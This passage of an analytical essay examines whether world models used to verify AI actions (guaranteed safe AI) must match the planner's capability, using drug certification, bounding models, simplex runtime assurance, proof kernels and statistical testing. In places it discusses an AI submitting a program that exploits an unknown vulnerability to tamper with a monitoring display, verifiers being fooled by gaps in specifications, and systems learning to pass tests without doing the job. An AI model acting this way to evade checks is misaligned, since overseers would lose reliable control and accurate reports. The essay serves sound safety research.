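The prediction about Kasparov depends on knowing what he is trying to do. If the drug planner is trying to lower blood pressure, its skill is a reason to expect lower blood pressure, but it gives little information about side effects on the liver. If the planner is trying to cause harm, its skill is a reason to block it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves compare a grandmaster with a novice to explain why people should worry about AI systems that are more intelligent than humans and don't share human interests. The building example depends on long experience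 with buildings rather than on anyone's aims. We may not have comparable experience with a new kind of molecule to justify near-certainty about its effects on the liver.

### When a shallow model is enough

Skalse's engineering examples are more useful for deciding when a model can be less capable than the system it certifies, because they show what allows people to leave so much out of the model. The rules of chess are short. Dalrymple and colleagues add that writing down the axioms of Euclidean geometry is much easier than writing a program that is good at proving theorems about it. Skalse concluded that, in general, the complexity of the space of possible policies grows much faster than the complexity of the environment.

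The comparison depends on the environment following short rules. Without such rules, a full model needs an entry for every combination of state and action, whereas a simple policy for one goal needs only one entry for each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, the model needs 100 entries and the policy needs 20. The human body follows the laws of chemistry, but nobody has a description of it nearly as short as the rules of chess. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it is "ultimately an empirical question" whether readable world models or readable policies are easier to create in a given domain.

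Another reason the bridge and the cryptographic protocol are simple is that engineers and cryptographers turn the hardest predictions into assumptions. An engineer who proves that a bridge can withstand an earthquake of a certain size doesn't predict whether a larger one will happen. A cryptographer who proves that nobody can break a protocol makes assumptions about what attackers can compute, and leaves out the possibility that someone will trick a user into revealing a password. The proofs are still valuable, but they support narrower claims than "the bridge will never fall" or "nobody will ever read your messages".

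Skalse also mentioned proofs that a program will finish within fixed limits on time and memory, which don't require a model of everything that could produce its inputs. For AI systems, he suggested specifications such as never communicating outside a trusted channel or never tampering with a particular sensor. These require a model of the channel or sensor and of the ways to get around it. A more capable planner doesn't change how the channel or sensor works, so the model may not need to improve with it.

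However, a more capable planner might break the rule in a way the engineers missed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have compromised formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware. They propose extending the proofs down to the physical level, starting with simple components such as sensors and memory devices. So even here, a shallow model is enough only if it includes every way the planner could break the rule. Including them all is more feasible for equipment that engineers designed than for an organ.

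The physiology model is Skalse's example of a model that is "narrow but deep". He asked why leaving out a huge amount of complexity, which works on a small scale, shouldn't also work on a medium or large one. One reason is that engineers design bridges and computers with parts that interact in limited, known ways, whereas in a body, a molecule that affects the gut can go on to affect the immune system, which can affect the liver. Depth also makes verification harder. Greenblatt pointed out that if a detailed model takes too much computing power to run on many inputs, proving anything about its predictions is likely to be impractical too.

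### What a reliable planner would show

Some people may doubt that any human or AI could model such a complicated world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the most worrying scenarios of losing control over AI already assume systems that can carry out complicated plans very reliably. If AI can be that capable, they think it is reasonable to assume that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives this some formal support, since it shows that an agent that reliably achieves long sequences of goals must contain a predictive model.

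But even if an accurate model can exist, humans may not be able to audit it. The planner's predictive knowledge may be spread across billions of learned numbers that nobody can read. Richens and colleagues cite AI systems that already solve prediction tasks in domains that humans cannot yet model. They also note that it is hard to audit an agent that knows more about the world than its supervisor. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that accurate models cannot exist, but not Greenblatt's doubt that people can build one they can read.

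Even the claim about accuracy is weaker than it looks, because a model can be dangerous without being reliable enough to certify safety. A plan to disable a country's electricity grid would be alarming if it had a 60% chance of success, but a model that is right 60% of the time cannot support a risk limit of 1 in 10,000. A planner can also adjust its plan as it sees the results, whereas the certifier of a drug has to decide before any patient takes it.

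Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the doubt would apply to every strategy for safe AI, because any strategy relies on some beliefs about the world. A world model makes those beliefs explicit. If no model can be accurate enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, presumably nothing else can ensure it either. This is a good answer to critics who rely on unstated assumptions, but it gives no reason to think that people can meet the most demanding specifications.

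Dalrymple and colleagues themselves come close to accepting parity for models of human behaviour. They doubt that anyone can build one that is both readable and highly accurate, and say that such a model "would constitute an AGI system", meaning an artificial general intelligence, able to do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. The model would need to know much of what people know. To predict what a chemist will say about a new molecule, for example, it would need to know a good deal of chemistry. They conclude that there may sometimes be a fundamental trade-off between readability and accuracy, and suggest using nondeterministic models of people, which list what people might do without predicting what they will do.

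Human behaviour affects even the drug certificate, because some patients will take a double dose after missing one or combine the medicine with alcohol. These behaviours are fairly limited, and doctors already know about them. An AI system that advises a government could affect people in far more ways, since its advice might change what thousands of them decide to do. Predicting the results accurately would require a model of their reasons for acting.

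### Which specifications require parity

Whether parity holds depends on the specification and on how an action could lead to a violation of it.

| Kind of specification | Example | Does parity hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of a formal system | A chess AI cannot lose within *n* moves | No, because the rules are short and stay the same as the player improves |
| Limits on equipment that people designed | An AI system never communicates outside a trusted channel | No, if the model includes every physical way around the limit |
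| Performance under stated conditions | A bridge withstands an earthquake of a given size | No, because the conditions replace the hardest predictions |
| Harm within one complicated natural system | A new drug causes serious harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 courses of treatment | Unsettled |
| Harm that depends on predicting people's decisions | Advice to a government does not lead to a war | Yes, or nearly, if the model must predict those decisions accurately |
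| Harm of any kind in an open-ended setting | A chatbot never gives harmful advice | Probably, because almost any fact about the world could matter |

In the drug example, whether the physiology model must be as capable as the planner depends largely on which molecules people want to certify. For close relatives of existing medicines, the harmful mechanisms may be mostly familiar, and one model could serve several generations of planners. But if people want molecules that work in ways no existing medicine does, the model has to cover biology that pharmacologists may not have discovered, and better planners may keep proposing molecules that depend on more of it. Nobody has yet shown how many valuable drugs are close relatives of existing ones, or how quickly the new kinds would come to depend on biology missing from a model that humans had managed to check.

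## Models that set bounds instead of predicting exactly

A world model might not need to predict what a drug will do to each patient if it can set reliable limits on what the drug could do. This would undercut the first premise of the critics' argument, that certifying an action requires predicting its consequences. The approach relies on sound over-approximation, which means building a model that allows for everything that can happen, and possibly more. The forecast "Tomorrow's temperature in London will be between −60 and 60°C" is sound but nearly useless. Narrowing the range to 14 to 16°C makes the forecast more informative, but it may then be false.

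If a verifier proves that no outcome the model allows is harmful, the real outcome won't be harmful either, because it is one of the outcomes the model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues include over-approximation in their definition of guaranteed safe AI, though only "if feasible".

### What makes a simplified model sound

The paper formally defines a "sound abstraction" in terms of a detailed description of a system, a simpler model, and a rule for translating detailed states into simple ones. Suppose someone runs the detailed system forward by a day and translates the result into simple terms. To be sound, the simpler model must allow that result when it starts from the translated original state, and this must be true for every starting state and every result the detailed system can produce.

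For example, a detailed description of a liver might list the amounts of thousands of compounds, while the simple model has only three states: normal, strained and failing. If some normal livers stay normal over a day, others become strained and a few fail, the simple model has to allow all three outcomes. A model that is sound for each day is also sound for a whole course of treatment, because the patient's real state is always among the states the model carries forward to the next day.

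However, the definition compares two mathematical descriptions. If engineers have a detailed circuit description they trust, they can prove a simpler model sound relative to it. Nobody has such a description of a liver, so people need evidence about livers to support the claim that the three-state model is sound.

### Possibilities without probabilities

Many over-approximations are nondeterministic, meaning that they list a system's possible behaviours without giving them probabilities, so a proof must cover all of them. Suppose some patients lack an enzyme that breaks down the new molecule. If the model gives this a probability of 3%, the verifier can average over patients with and without the enzyme. If the model only lists both possibilities, the molecule must meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 even among patients who lack the enzyme. This requirement is stricter, but nobody has to know how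 common those patients are.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest nondeterministic models of people, in which each person would have a set of possible behaviours. The verifier would have to show that the specification holds for all of them. For example, a model might allow each patient to take zero, one or two tablets a day, which gives more than 200 trillion possible sequences per patient over 30 days. If the verifier can prove that, in the model, a higher dose never reduces the risk, it only has to check the case where the patient takes two tablets every day.

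Someone still has to decide what goes on the list. If the model allowed for the few people who will swallow a whole packet at once, even paracetamol would fail, because an overdose can destroy the liver. If the model leaves such overdoses out, the certificate holds only if patients don't take them, which seems reasonable for a medicine with a clear label.

### How quickly bounds widen

Suppose the new molecule leaves a toxic by-product in the liver, and the by-product's level can rise or fall by up to 10% each day. After *n* days, the level must be between 0.9ⁿ and 1.1ⁿ times its starting value.

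| Days | Lowest possible level | Highest possible level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 117 |

If the by-product damages the liver at three times its starting level, the model can rule out damage for only 11 days, because its upper bound rises from 2.85 times the starting level on day 11 to 3.14 times on day 12. After that the bound is still true but too loose to rule out damage, so the verifier would have to reject a 50-day treatment even if no patient's level ever doubled.

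A probabilistic model would give a much narrower range. If the level rose or fell by 10% each day on the toss of a fair coin, then after 50 days it would be between 0.19 and 3.2 times its starting value in more than 95% of patients. The chance of reaching 117 would be about 1 in 10¹⁵. But these figures depend on each day's change being independent of the last. In a patient whose body cannot clear the by-product, the level might rise every day. The bounds include this case, which is practically impossible under the coin-toss model.

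Builders can tighten the bounds by adding knowledge. For instance, if the kidneys remove the by-product faster as it builds up, its level may never rise above a certain point. But each addition is another claim about the body that someone has to validate.

Shortening the period that the bounds must cover also helps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Similarly, doctors could measure the by-product once a week. It can rise at most 1.95-fold in seven days, so a patient could safely continue for another week if the measured level was no more than 1.5 times the original. Many patients might then complete the 50-day treatment, although the model could not have certified the full course in advance. But a shorter period leaves less time to complete the next verification.

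A short period without harm proves little if later harm is already unavoidable. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It won't hit the wall in the next hundredth of a second, but no driver could stop it in time. They therefore count a state as safe only if the control system can keep the car from hitting the wall from then on. Likewise, the weekly test protects patients only if stopping the drug also stops the by-product from rising. If the level keeps rising for a month after the last tablet, the bounds have to cover that month as well.

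### Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds on open domains

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, uses over-approximation to answer critics who think the world is too complicated to model. She argues that soundness matters more than exactness. Everything the model implies has to be true, but the model can leave out many truths. It might establish that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature, and this may not require complete knowledge of the system's starting conditions.

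Her most ambitious example is guaranteeing that a virus cannot infect humans. She suggests comparing each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and checking whether any pair would let the virus in. This avoids having to predict details such as how often an infected person will cough, which would take impossible amounts of measurement and computation. She accepts that the test is beyond current capabilities and would also reject some useful gene therapies.

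This proposal is attractive because it replaces a simulation of the whole body with a finite list of comparisons. But the guarantee holds only if checking proteins in pairs is enough. Herpes simplex, for example, uses several of its proteins together to enter a cell, so a check that considered them only one at a time might miss it. Biologists could extend the check to cover herpes because they know about it, but they could not do the same for a way of entering cells that nobody has discovered.

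Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted and turned down an offer of co-authorship, called it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible. He supports using formal tools alongside current safety practices. He objects that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but point to the need for guarantees on current or near-future AI to argue that it is important. Another critic asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A list of everything a person might do after reading a persuasive message would include terrible things, and a verifier that had to account for all of them would block almost every message.

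Ammann largely agrees about open domains, and she does not consider the approach promising for chatbots. Like Dalrymple, she favours problems that scientists already understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate. She expects many narrow applications to add up to something valuable. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many important problems are closed enough for the approach to work, and general arguments about soundness can't settle that. The demonstration project that Hatfield-Dodds asked for would be better evidence, especially if it involved a problem that engineers cannot already handle with existing tools.

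### Roger's objection about unknown vulnerabilities

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, raised a related problem in response to an earlier version of Dalrymple's plan. Suppose someone wants a screen that reliably shows which programs are running on their computer. An AI system might submit a program that changes what appears on the screen by exploiting a zero-day, a vulnerability the software's makers don't know about. Roger asked whether the world model would have to include every zero-day in advance.

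A harmless program and an attack may look the same in the terms the world model uses. A sound model must then allow for tampering by either program, so the verifier blocks both. If the builders leave tampering out of the model because they think it too unlikely, the verifier approves both, and the attack succeeds. Greenblatt used this example in the discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues to argue that caution would not help. He thought that telling the two programs apart would probably take nearly as much intelligence as the AI system has.

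One reply to Roger was that developers could reject any program the model cannot clear, and penalise the AI system for writing it during training. The system would then learn to write simpler programs that are easier to check. Developers would only need to prove that each program is very unlikely to exploit a zero-day, not that the computer has none. Roger agreed that this seemed easier, but doubted that anyone would soon manage it for programs that do useful work. His respondent admitted that usefulness matters, since a useless system could also be safe.

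Engineers can also change the computer. They have built seL4, a small operating-system core, and proved that its code meets its specification. On a machine made entirely of parts verified this way, a simple limit on what programs can do might hold. Toxicologists can't redesign the liver to fit a simple model, so they can only restrict which molecules and doses people take, and which people take them.

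Roger's dilemma arises wherever harmful and harmless actions look alike in every description that is simple enough to check. This often happens in drug discovery. Ethanol and methanol are both small, simple alcohols, but a modest amount of methanol can blind or kill. Chemists know why, but they would not know for two newly invented molecules. Gene therapies resemble viruses in that both must get into cells, and honest advice can resemble manipulation.

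The dilemma is less serious where harm means that one measurable quantity crosses a limit. Dalrymple points out that people can protect their hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. An aircraft's height above the ground is another such quantity, and engineers have built a successful safety system around it.

### The simplex architecture

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the simplex architecture, in which engineers pair a high-performance controller that they have not verified with a simpler backup that they can verify. A monitor switches to the backup when the system approaches an unsafe region.

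The main controller may be a neural network or a human, and the engineers don't need to understand how it decides. They need a model good enough to establish whether the backup could still keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that this verification does not become harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. So within this architecture, the model can be far less capable than the main controller.

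Even the backup doesn't have to be simple. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the backup is safe. In one of its case studies, neural networks control groups of F-16 fighters and sometimes issue unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions.

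The US Air Force already uses a system of this general kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), with the pilot as the complex controller. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the automatic part uses no machine learning. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system uses navigation data, the aircraft's known performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether a crash is imminent. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

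Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot fainted during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under 10 seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when the system took over and pulled the aircraft out of its dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which also helped develop it, counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The two pages may simply have been updated at different times. These are good results, but a count of rescues doesn't show how often the system failed. AFRL also claims that the system can prevent 98% of the deaths that occur when pilots accidentally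 fly F-16s into the ground.

The system would be much less useful if its bounds were loose. Fighter pilots often need to fly low, and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) warns that early or false activations disrupt their work and damage their trust. The recovery should therefore begin as late as possible, on a path that comes up to the safety buffer without entering it. Engineers can set such tight limits because they know how the aircraft responds to its controls and the ground does not move.

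The model still leaves things out. The system depends on GPS and the terrain database, and it does not prevent mid-air collisions, which AFRL says account for about 24% of F-16 losses. The engineers have developed another system to prevent those collisions.

For the drug, the obvious backup is to stop treatment. This may work for damage that develops slowly, shows up in blood tests and heals afterwards. It would not save a patient who has a fatal allergic reaction minutes after the first tablet, so the certifier would have to rule out that kind of harm before treatment starts.

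### Judging whether the bounds leave anything out

Humans still have to judge whether a model that sets bounds excludes anything that could happen, although they no longer have to judge whether its predictions are exact. Hobbs and colleagues recommend nondeterministic models that allow for differences from the real system, but someone has to decide how large a difference to allow.

Bounds that are too wide are easier to notice than bounds that are too narrow, because the verifier rejects good molecules and the developers complain. Bounds that are too narrow let more molecules pass, and the mistake may go unnoticed until patients fall ill. Developers who want approvals therefore have a reason to keep narrowing the bounds, and run-time monitoring may reveal that they went too far only after someone has taken the drug.

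Some bounds are easy for a human to judge. A patient who swallows 10 milligrams of a molecule cannot have more than 10 milligrams of it in the liver, and any toxicologist can confirm this without understanding the rest of the model. But the bound doesn't show that the drug is safe, since a much smaller amount of botulinum toxin can kill. To certify the drug, the model needs stronger bounds, such as a limit of 10% on how much the by-product can rise each day.

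Toxicologists would struggle to confirm that claim by reading the model, because the claim covers every patient and every mechanism, including mechanisms no textbook describes. But they could look for patients whose level rose by more than 10% in a day, and one reliable case would refute the claim. Finding no such case would support the claim only to the extent that they had measured enough patients like those who will take the drug.

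## What proof checking takes over and what it leaves to human judgement

If toxicologists accept that the by-product can rise by no more than 10% a day, a computer can work out what follows without their further help. Mathematicians have relied on computers in this way for decades, and their experience shows which judgements this saves people from making.

### How a kernel checks a proof

A formal proof is a sequence of lines in a language with exact rules. Each line must be an axiom (a statement people accept without proof) or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. One rule lets the author write "B" after writing "A" and "if A, then B". Suppose one line states that the by-product stays below three times its starting level for 11 days, and another states that if it does, the liver comes to no harm in that time. The author may then add that the liver comes to no harm for 11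 days.

The part of a proof checker that applies these rules is its kernel. It only compares patterns of symbols, so it can check a proof about livers without any information about what a liver is. HOL Light's kernel is only a few hundred lines long. In systems such as Lean and HOL Light, much larger programs help people and AI systems search for proofs. Those programs may have many bugs, but no statement becomes a theorem until the kernel has accepted every step. It therefore doesn't matter who found the proof. Unless the kernel itself has a bug, it will reject an invalid proof, whether the AI system that submitted it made a mistake or was trying to deceive people.

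Someone who wants to use the theorem still has to trust the kernel, the axioms, the definitions and the statement itself. Programmers can read the kernel's code, and anyone who doubts it can check the proof with a second kernel that other people wrote. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, usually at most three standard ones for ordinary mathematics. The list also shows whether the proof relies on Lean's placeholder for unfinished work. The definitions and the statement take more thought, because the kernel can't check whether they express what people meant.

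### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no way of packing equal balls fills more than about 74% of space, the density of oranges stacked in a pyramid. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The journal *Annals of Mathematics* asked a panel of 12 referees to check it. The referees were experts and nobody was trying to mislead them, but after about four years they had not managed to confirm all the computer calculations and had no energy left to continue. They were 99% certain that the proof was correct, and the journal published it without full confirmation.

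Hales responded by starting a project to turn the whole argument into a formal proof. He and about 20 colleagues finished it in 2014, correcting mistakes in the original argument as they went. One group of calculations took about 5,000 hours of processor time, and nobody has to check them by hand.

The theorem itself fits in a few lines. Let *V* be any set of points in space that are all at least 2 units apart, so that balls of radius 1 centred on them don't overlap. Then there is a number *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1, the number of points of *V* within distance *r* of the origin is at most:

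π*r*³/√18 + *cr*²

The second term allows for balls near the edge of the region. It matters less as *r* grows, so over large regions the balls can fill at most π/√18, or about 74%, of the space.

A reader has to decide whether the formal statement really is Kepler's conjecture. In the theorem, a single number *c* works for every *r*. If Hales and his colleagues had instead written that for every *r* there is some *c*, the theorem would have been trivial, because one could choose a huge *c* each time. The kernel would still have accepted a proof of it. But a mathematician can catch that mistake in minutes, whereas 12 referees could not finish checking the original proof in four years.

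### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

After OpenAI's release of October 2026, mathematicians faced the referees' problem on a much larger scale. If a result has a Lean version, a mathematician who finds the manuscript unintelligible can skip the argument and check whether the formal statement and its definitions match the manuscript's claim. Most of the main results have no Lean version, so someone still has to follow the reasoning behind them.

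Lean can catch some errors like the one that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts after a day. Lean's kernel would reject any step that a wrong sign made invalid, but it would accept a wrong sign in the statement being proved if the altered statement also had a valid proof. Three withdrawals are weak evidence about how many errors remain, since a day is far too short for people to read 722 manuscripts.

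Mathematicians also read proofs to learn why a theorem is true, and a Lean file may teach them little about that. This is a serious loss for mathematics, but it matters less for drug certificates, because a regulator who wants to know whether a conclusion follows from a model doesn't need the proof to explain why it does.

### Statements that miss what people meant

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that attackers could decrypt traffic on Wi-Fi networks that used the WPA2 security standard. Other researchers had proved years earlier that WPA2's "handshake", the exchange in which two devices agree on a secret key, was secure. The attack didn't contradict their proof that an attacker could not learn the key, but their formal model did not cover when a device installs it. Vanhoef and Piessens found a way to make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset a counter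 whose values should never repeat with the same key, and the repetition exposed the messages.

Google DeepMind's verification of the protocol that encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp shows how people now try to avoid such gaps. According to a Punjabi news report by ETV Bharat (2026), researchers worked with AI models to turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. AI agents then wrote more than six million lines of Lean to prove that the code running on users' devices meets those specifications. The work took four weeks instead of the years expert teams would normally need. The agents also audited the proofs and marked parts for humans to recheck.

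To test whether the method could tell good code from bad, the researchers took a copy of Signal's code and put back two bugs that developers had fixed. The system proved that both buggy versions were insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications exclude at least those two mistakes, though the test can't reveal a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

The news report's title means "Nobody else can read users' private WhatsApp chats". The proof concerns Signal's core cryptographic code, so it doesn't rule out somebody reading the messages over the user's shoulder. The researchers presumably never meant it to, but a user who saw only the title might think it did.

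Similar mistakes could make a drug certificate worthless. Suppose the theorem covers every patient whose kidneys filter more than 60 litres a minute, and the author meant millilitres. No patient meets the condition, so the theorem is true for every molecule, including cyanide. Or suppose the theorem limits the harm rate, defined as the number of patients harmed divided by the number treated. Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a group with no patients has a harm rate of zero and passes. Toxicologists could catch both mistakes without reading the proof if they asked the certifier to assess a few well-known poisons.

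Omissions from a specification are harder to catch. A specification that covered only harm to the patient would have missed the worst effect of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children whose mothers took it in pregnancy. Doctors can understand and discuss such a specification without help from AI, but they will notice the omission only if one of them thinks of harm to the unborn child.

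Having a language model write the specification saves effort but adds another output to check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies of formal methods for AI agents, found that translations from ordinary language into formal language are mostly correct in form but often wrong in meaning. It warns that a proof built on such a translation can give false assurance, because the proof is valid even though the translation is wrong.

 

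Even a correct rule about single actions may not produce the outcome people want. In one study in the survey, AI agents carried out transactions for customers, and blocking most of the unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task. In the drug case, a certifier that correctly blocks every dangerous dose could still leave a patient halfway through a treatment that is harmful to stop.

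### When the definitions describe a body

Most of the Kepler proof is argument, which the kernel checks, so people only have to judge the short statement being proved. In the drug example, the certified statement is that, according to the physiology model, this molecule at this dose causes serious harm with a probability below 0.0001. The model is part of that statement, so people still have to judge its two million lines, even though the kernel can confirm that the conclusion follows from them.

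The physiology model can be exactly what its builders intended and still be false about patients, whereas a mathematician's definition of a packing cannot be false, though it may differ from what readers have in mind. A claim that the builders add as an axiom, such as the limit of 10% a day, can also be false. If a single patient's level rises by 30% in a day, the axiom is false, but the kernel will still accept proofs that rely on it.

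Proof checking can still make the model easier to judge. Builders might derive the 10% limit from how fast certain enzymes work and how fast the kidneys clear the by-product, two rates that laboratories can measure separately. And if the model's claims about the body are written as axioms, Lean can list the ones a certificate uses. Perhaps only 40 of 10,000 claims matter for a given molecule, and toxicologists could concentrate on those. But one of the 40 would probably have to be the claim that the body has no other way of turning the molecule into a poison, and to check it, toxicologists would have to look for everything the model leaves out.

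Faster proving also frees people's time for this work. Whenever toxicologists correct the model, someone has to prove the certificates again, and redoing proofs has traditionally been one of the main burdens of formal methods. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which one specialist used many AI agents to do research and engineering, with a kernel checking every mathematical claim. It concludes that at AI speed, checking stops being an overhead and becomes essential to productivity. The paper doesn't claim that other researchers would get the same results, but if they did, revising the model would take little effort beyond the toxicologists' own.

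The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* raises two problems with applying proofs to real systems. The first is that computers store most numbers with limited precision, so a proof that treats them as exact may not apply to the program that runs. More careful proofs can solve this problem. Hales's team, for instance, had the computer keep track of rounding errors in its calculations. The second is that reality is partly unknown, and no proof can supply the facts we lack, such as those about livers.

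Ammann points out that someone who receives a proof from another organisation needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. A certificate for a pure compound, for example, doesn't cover a batch that picked up a toxic impurity in the factory.

### Verified code world models

In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had language models write world models as ordinary programs. A person specifies the possible states, the actions, the rules in plain language, and some invariants (conditions that must always hold). A language model then writes a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The system accepts the program if it has the right form and keeps the invariants in a set of trial runs. A second language model may also criticise it. "Verified" has a weaker meaning here than in a Lean proof,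 which covers every case rather than a set of trial runs.

The researchers tested the method on three small simulated worlds, one of them a queue of patients who can deteriorate, and compared the accepted programs with correct ones they had written by hand. The accepted programs matched these exactly in all 24 simulations of 20 steps. A language model that predicted each next state directly made at least one mistake in every simulation. Such a predictor accumulates errors from step to step, which a program with the right rules avoids.

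Schwoebel and colleagues write that this moves the gap between model and environment but does not remove it. Any remaining error is in the specification (the declared rules) or in perception (the step that turns raw observations into the symbols the program uses). In the drug case, a wrong rule might be that an enzyme works equally fast in everyone. A perception error might be a blood test that gives the wrong value for a patient's kidney function, so that the program correctly simulates someone whose kidneys work better or worse than the patient's.

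The checks also missed errors in the programs themselves. When the researchers used a weak language model with 3 billion parameters, every program it wrote passed the checks, but none followed the rules correctly in every case. The same could happen with a model of the body. A model in which the drug never reaches the liver still satisfies the invariant that no organ contains more of the drug than the patient swallowed.

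The perfect score shows that a language model can turn stated rules into a correct program, which is encouraging for systems whose rules people already know. The researchers limit their claims to domains where someone can write the rules down. Because they judged each program against another program, the experiment provides no evidence that a language model can discover the rules of a real hospital or a liver.

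Where nobody can state the rules, a system has to learn them from data. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. Its world model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but forklifts the robot has never seen also use it. A proof based on this model would certify the shortcut as safe. Delgrange proposes that the system keep estimating how well its model fits each part of the environment, and that the verifier not certify routes where the estimated fit is poor. This is a sensible defence for a robot that can detect that it has rarely visited a place, but it is harder to know which features make a new molecule unfamiliar.

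### ARIA's change of course

The Safeguarded AI programme has shifted its money towards tools for formal modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, Dalrymple said he had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help. He instead broadened the programme's toolkit to cover areas such as software, hardware and systems of many AI agents.

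Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would use the tools in training. A system rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them without doing the job properly. A kernel accepts only a proof that covers every case, which makes the reward much harder to get by cheating. However, a system could still exploit a specification that leaves something out, so getting the specification right matters more as proof-finders improve.

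According to Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, £18 million moved into the toolkit. The thesis adds that the programme also made the change because timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely, so it would concentrate on making society more resilient.

Ammann accepts that proof checking leaves people with important judgements to make. As AI systems produce more proofs, she writes, the trusted base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans need to understand and audit carefully. Her list of capabilities that the programme still wants people to develop includes auditing tools that would point out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also includes scalable oversight, by which she means helping humans keep a grounded understanding of research that moves orders of magnitude faster than they are used to. If this works,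 a small team could reliably audit a much larger group of AI agents.

This supports a modest version of the critics' conclusion, since a leading programme for certifying world models treats scalable oversight as part of its unfinished work. But it doesn't show that the remaining work is as hard as judging each action. An auditor who only has to read the specifications and assumptions can skip the proofs, which ran to millions of lines in the Signal case.

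The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its research agenda, and predicts that it will secure many vulnerable components without eliminating all risks. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes a report on whether formal methods could secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. Engineers can often state how the parts of these systems should behave because they designed them. But Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that even for software, someone must first write the specification, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

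For assumptions about the physical world, an auditor also needs measurements. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, points out that mechanical engineers already use tables of values for things like the viscosity of lubricants and the loads that ball bearings can bear. These values came from combining physics with experiments, and the better engineers understood the physics, the fewer experiments they needed. Even without any physics, he argues, people can build a probabilistic model with statistical guarantees from experiments alone, provided that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases they will use the model for. That condition is hard to meet if a planner keeps inventing new kinds of molecules.

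## Testing the model by its predictions

A toxicologist who cannot follow a two-million-line model can still check whether its forecasts come true. If the model predicts how much of a drug will be in a patient's blood after six hours, a nurse can take a sample then and compare. Biologists came to rely on AI predictions of protein shapes partly because so many of them agreed with experiments. Testing forecasts is the most direct challenge to the critics' fourth premise, that humans cannot assess such a capable model. People can count correct forecasts without understanding how the model produced them, and they need no more forecasts to test a two-million-line model than a two-line one.

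### The rule of three

Suppose doctors give *n* courses of a drug and no patient suffers serious harm. If each course independently causes serious harm with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher *p* would produce at least one case of serious harm more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

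Doctors need about 30,000 harm-free courses of treatment to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000. Companies usually give a new drug to a few thousand people before it goes on sale, and if none of 3,000 people is harmed, the bound is still only 1 in 1,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver. They conclude that its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles. That is true in a weak sense of "probably", since a car that fails once every million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving its first million miles without a failure. For 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the car would have to drive three million miles without a failure.

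A safe drug can also fail the test. If the true rate of harm is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, there is a 78% chance that the drug will harm at least one of 30,000 patients. Doctors could then continue the trial, but one case of harm raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so they would need about 47,000 courses in total.

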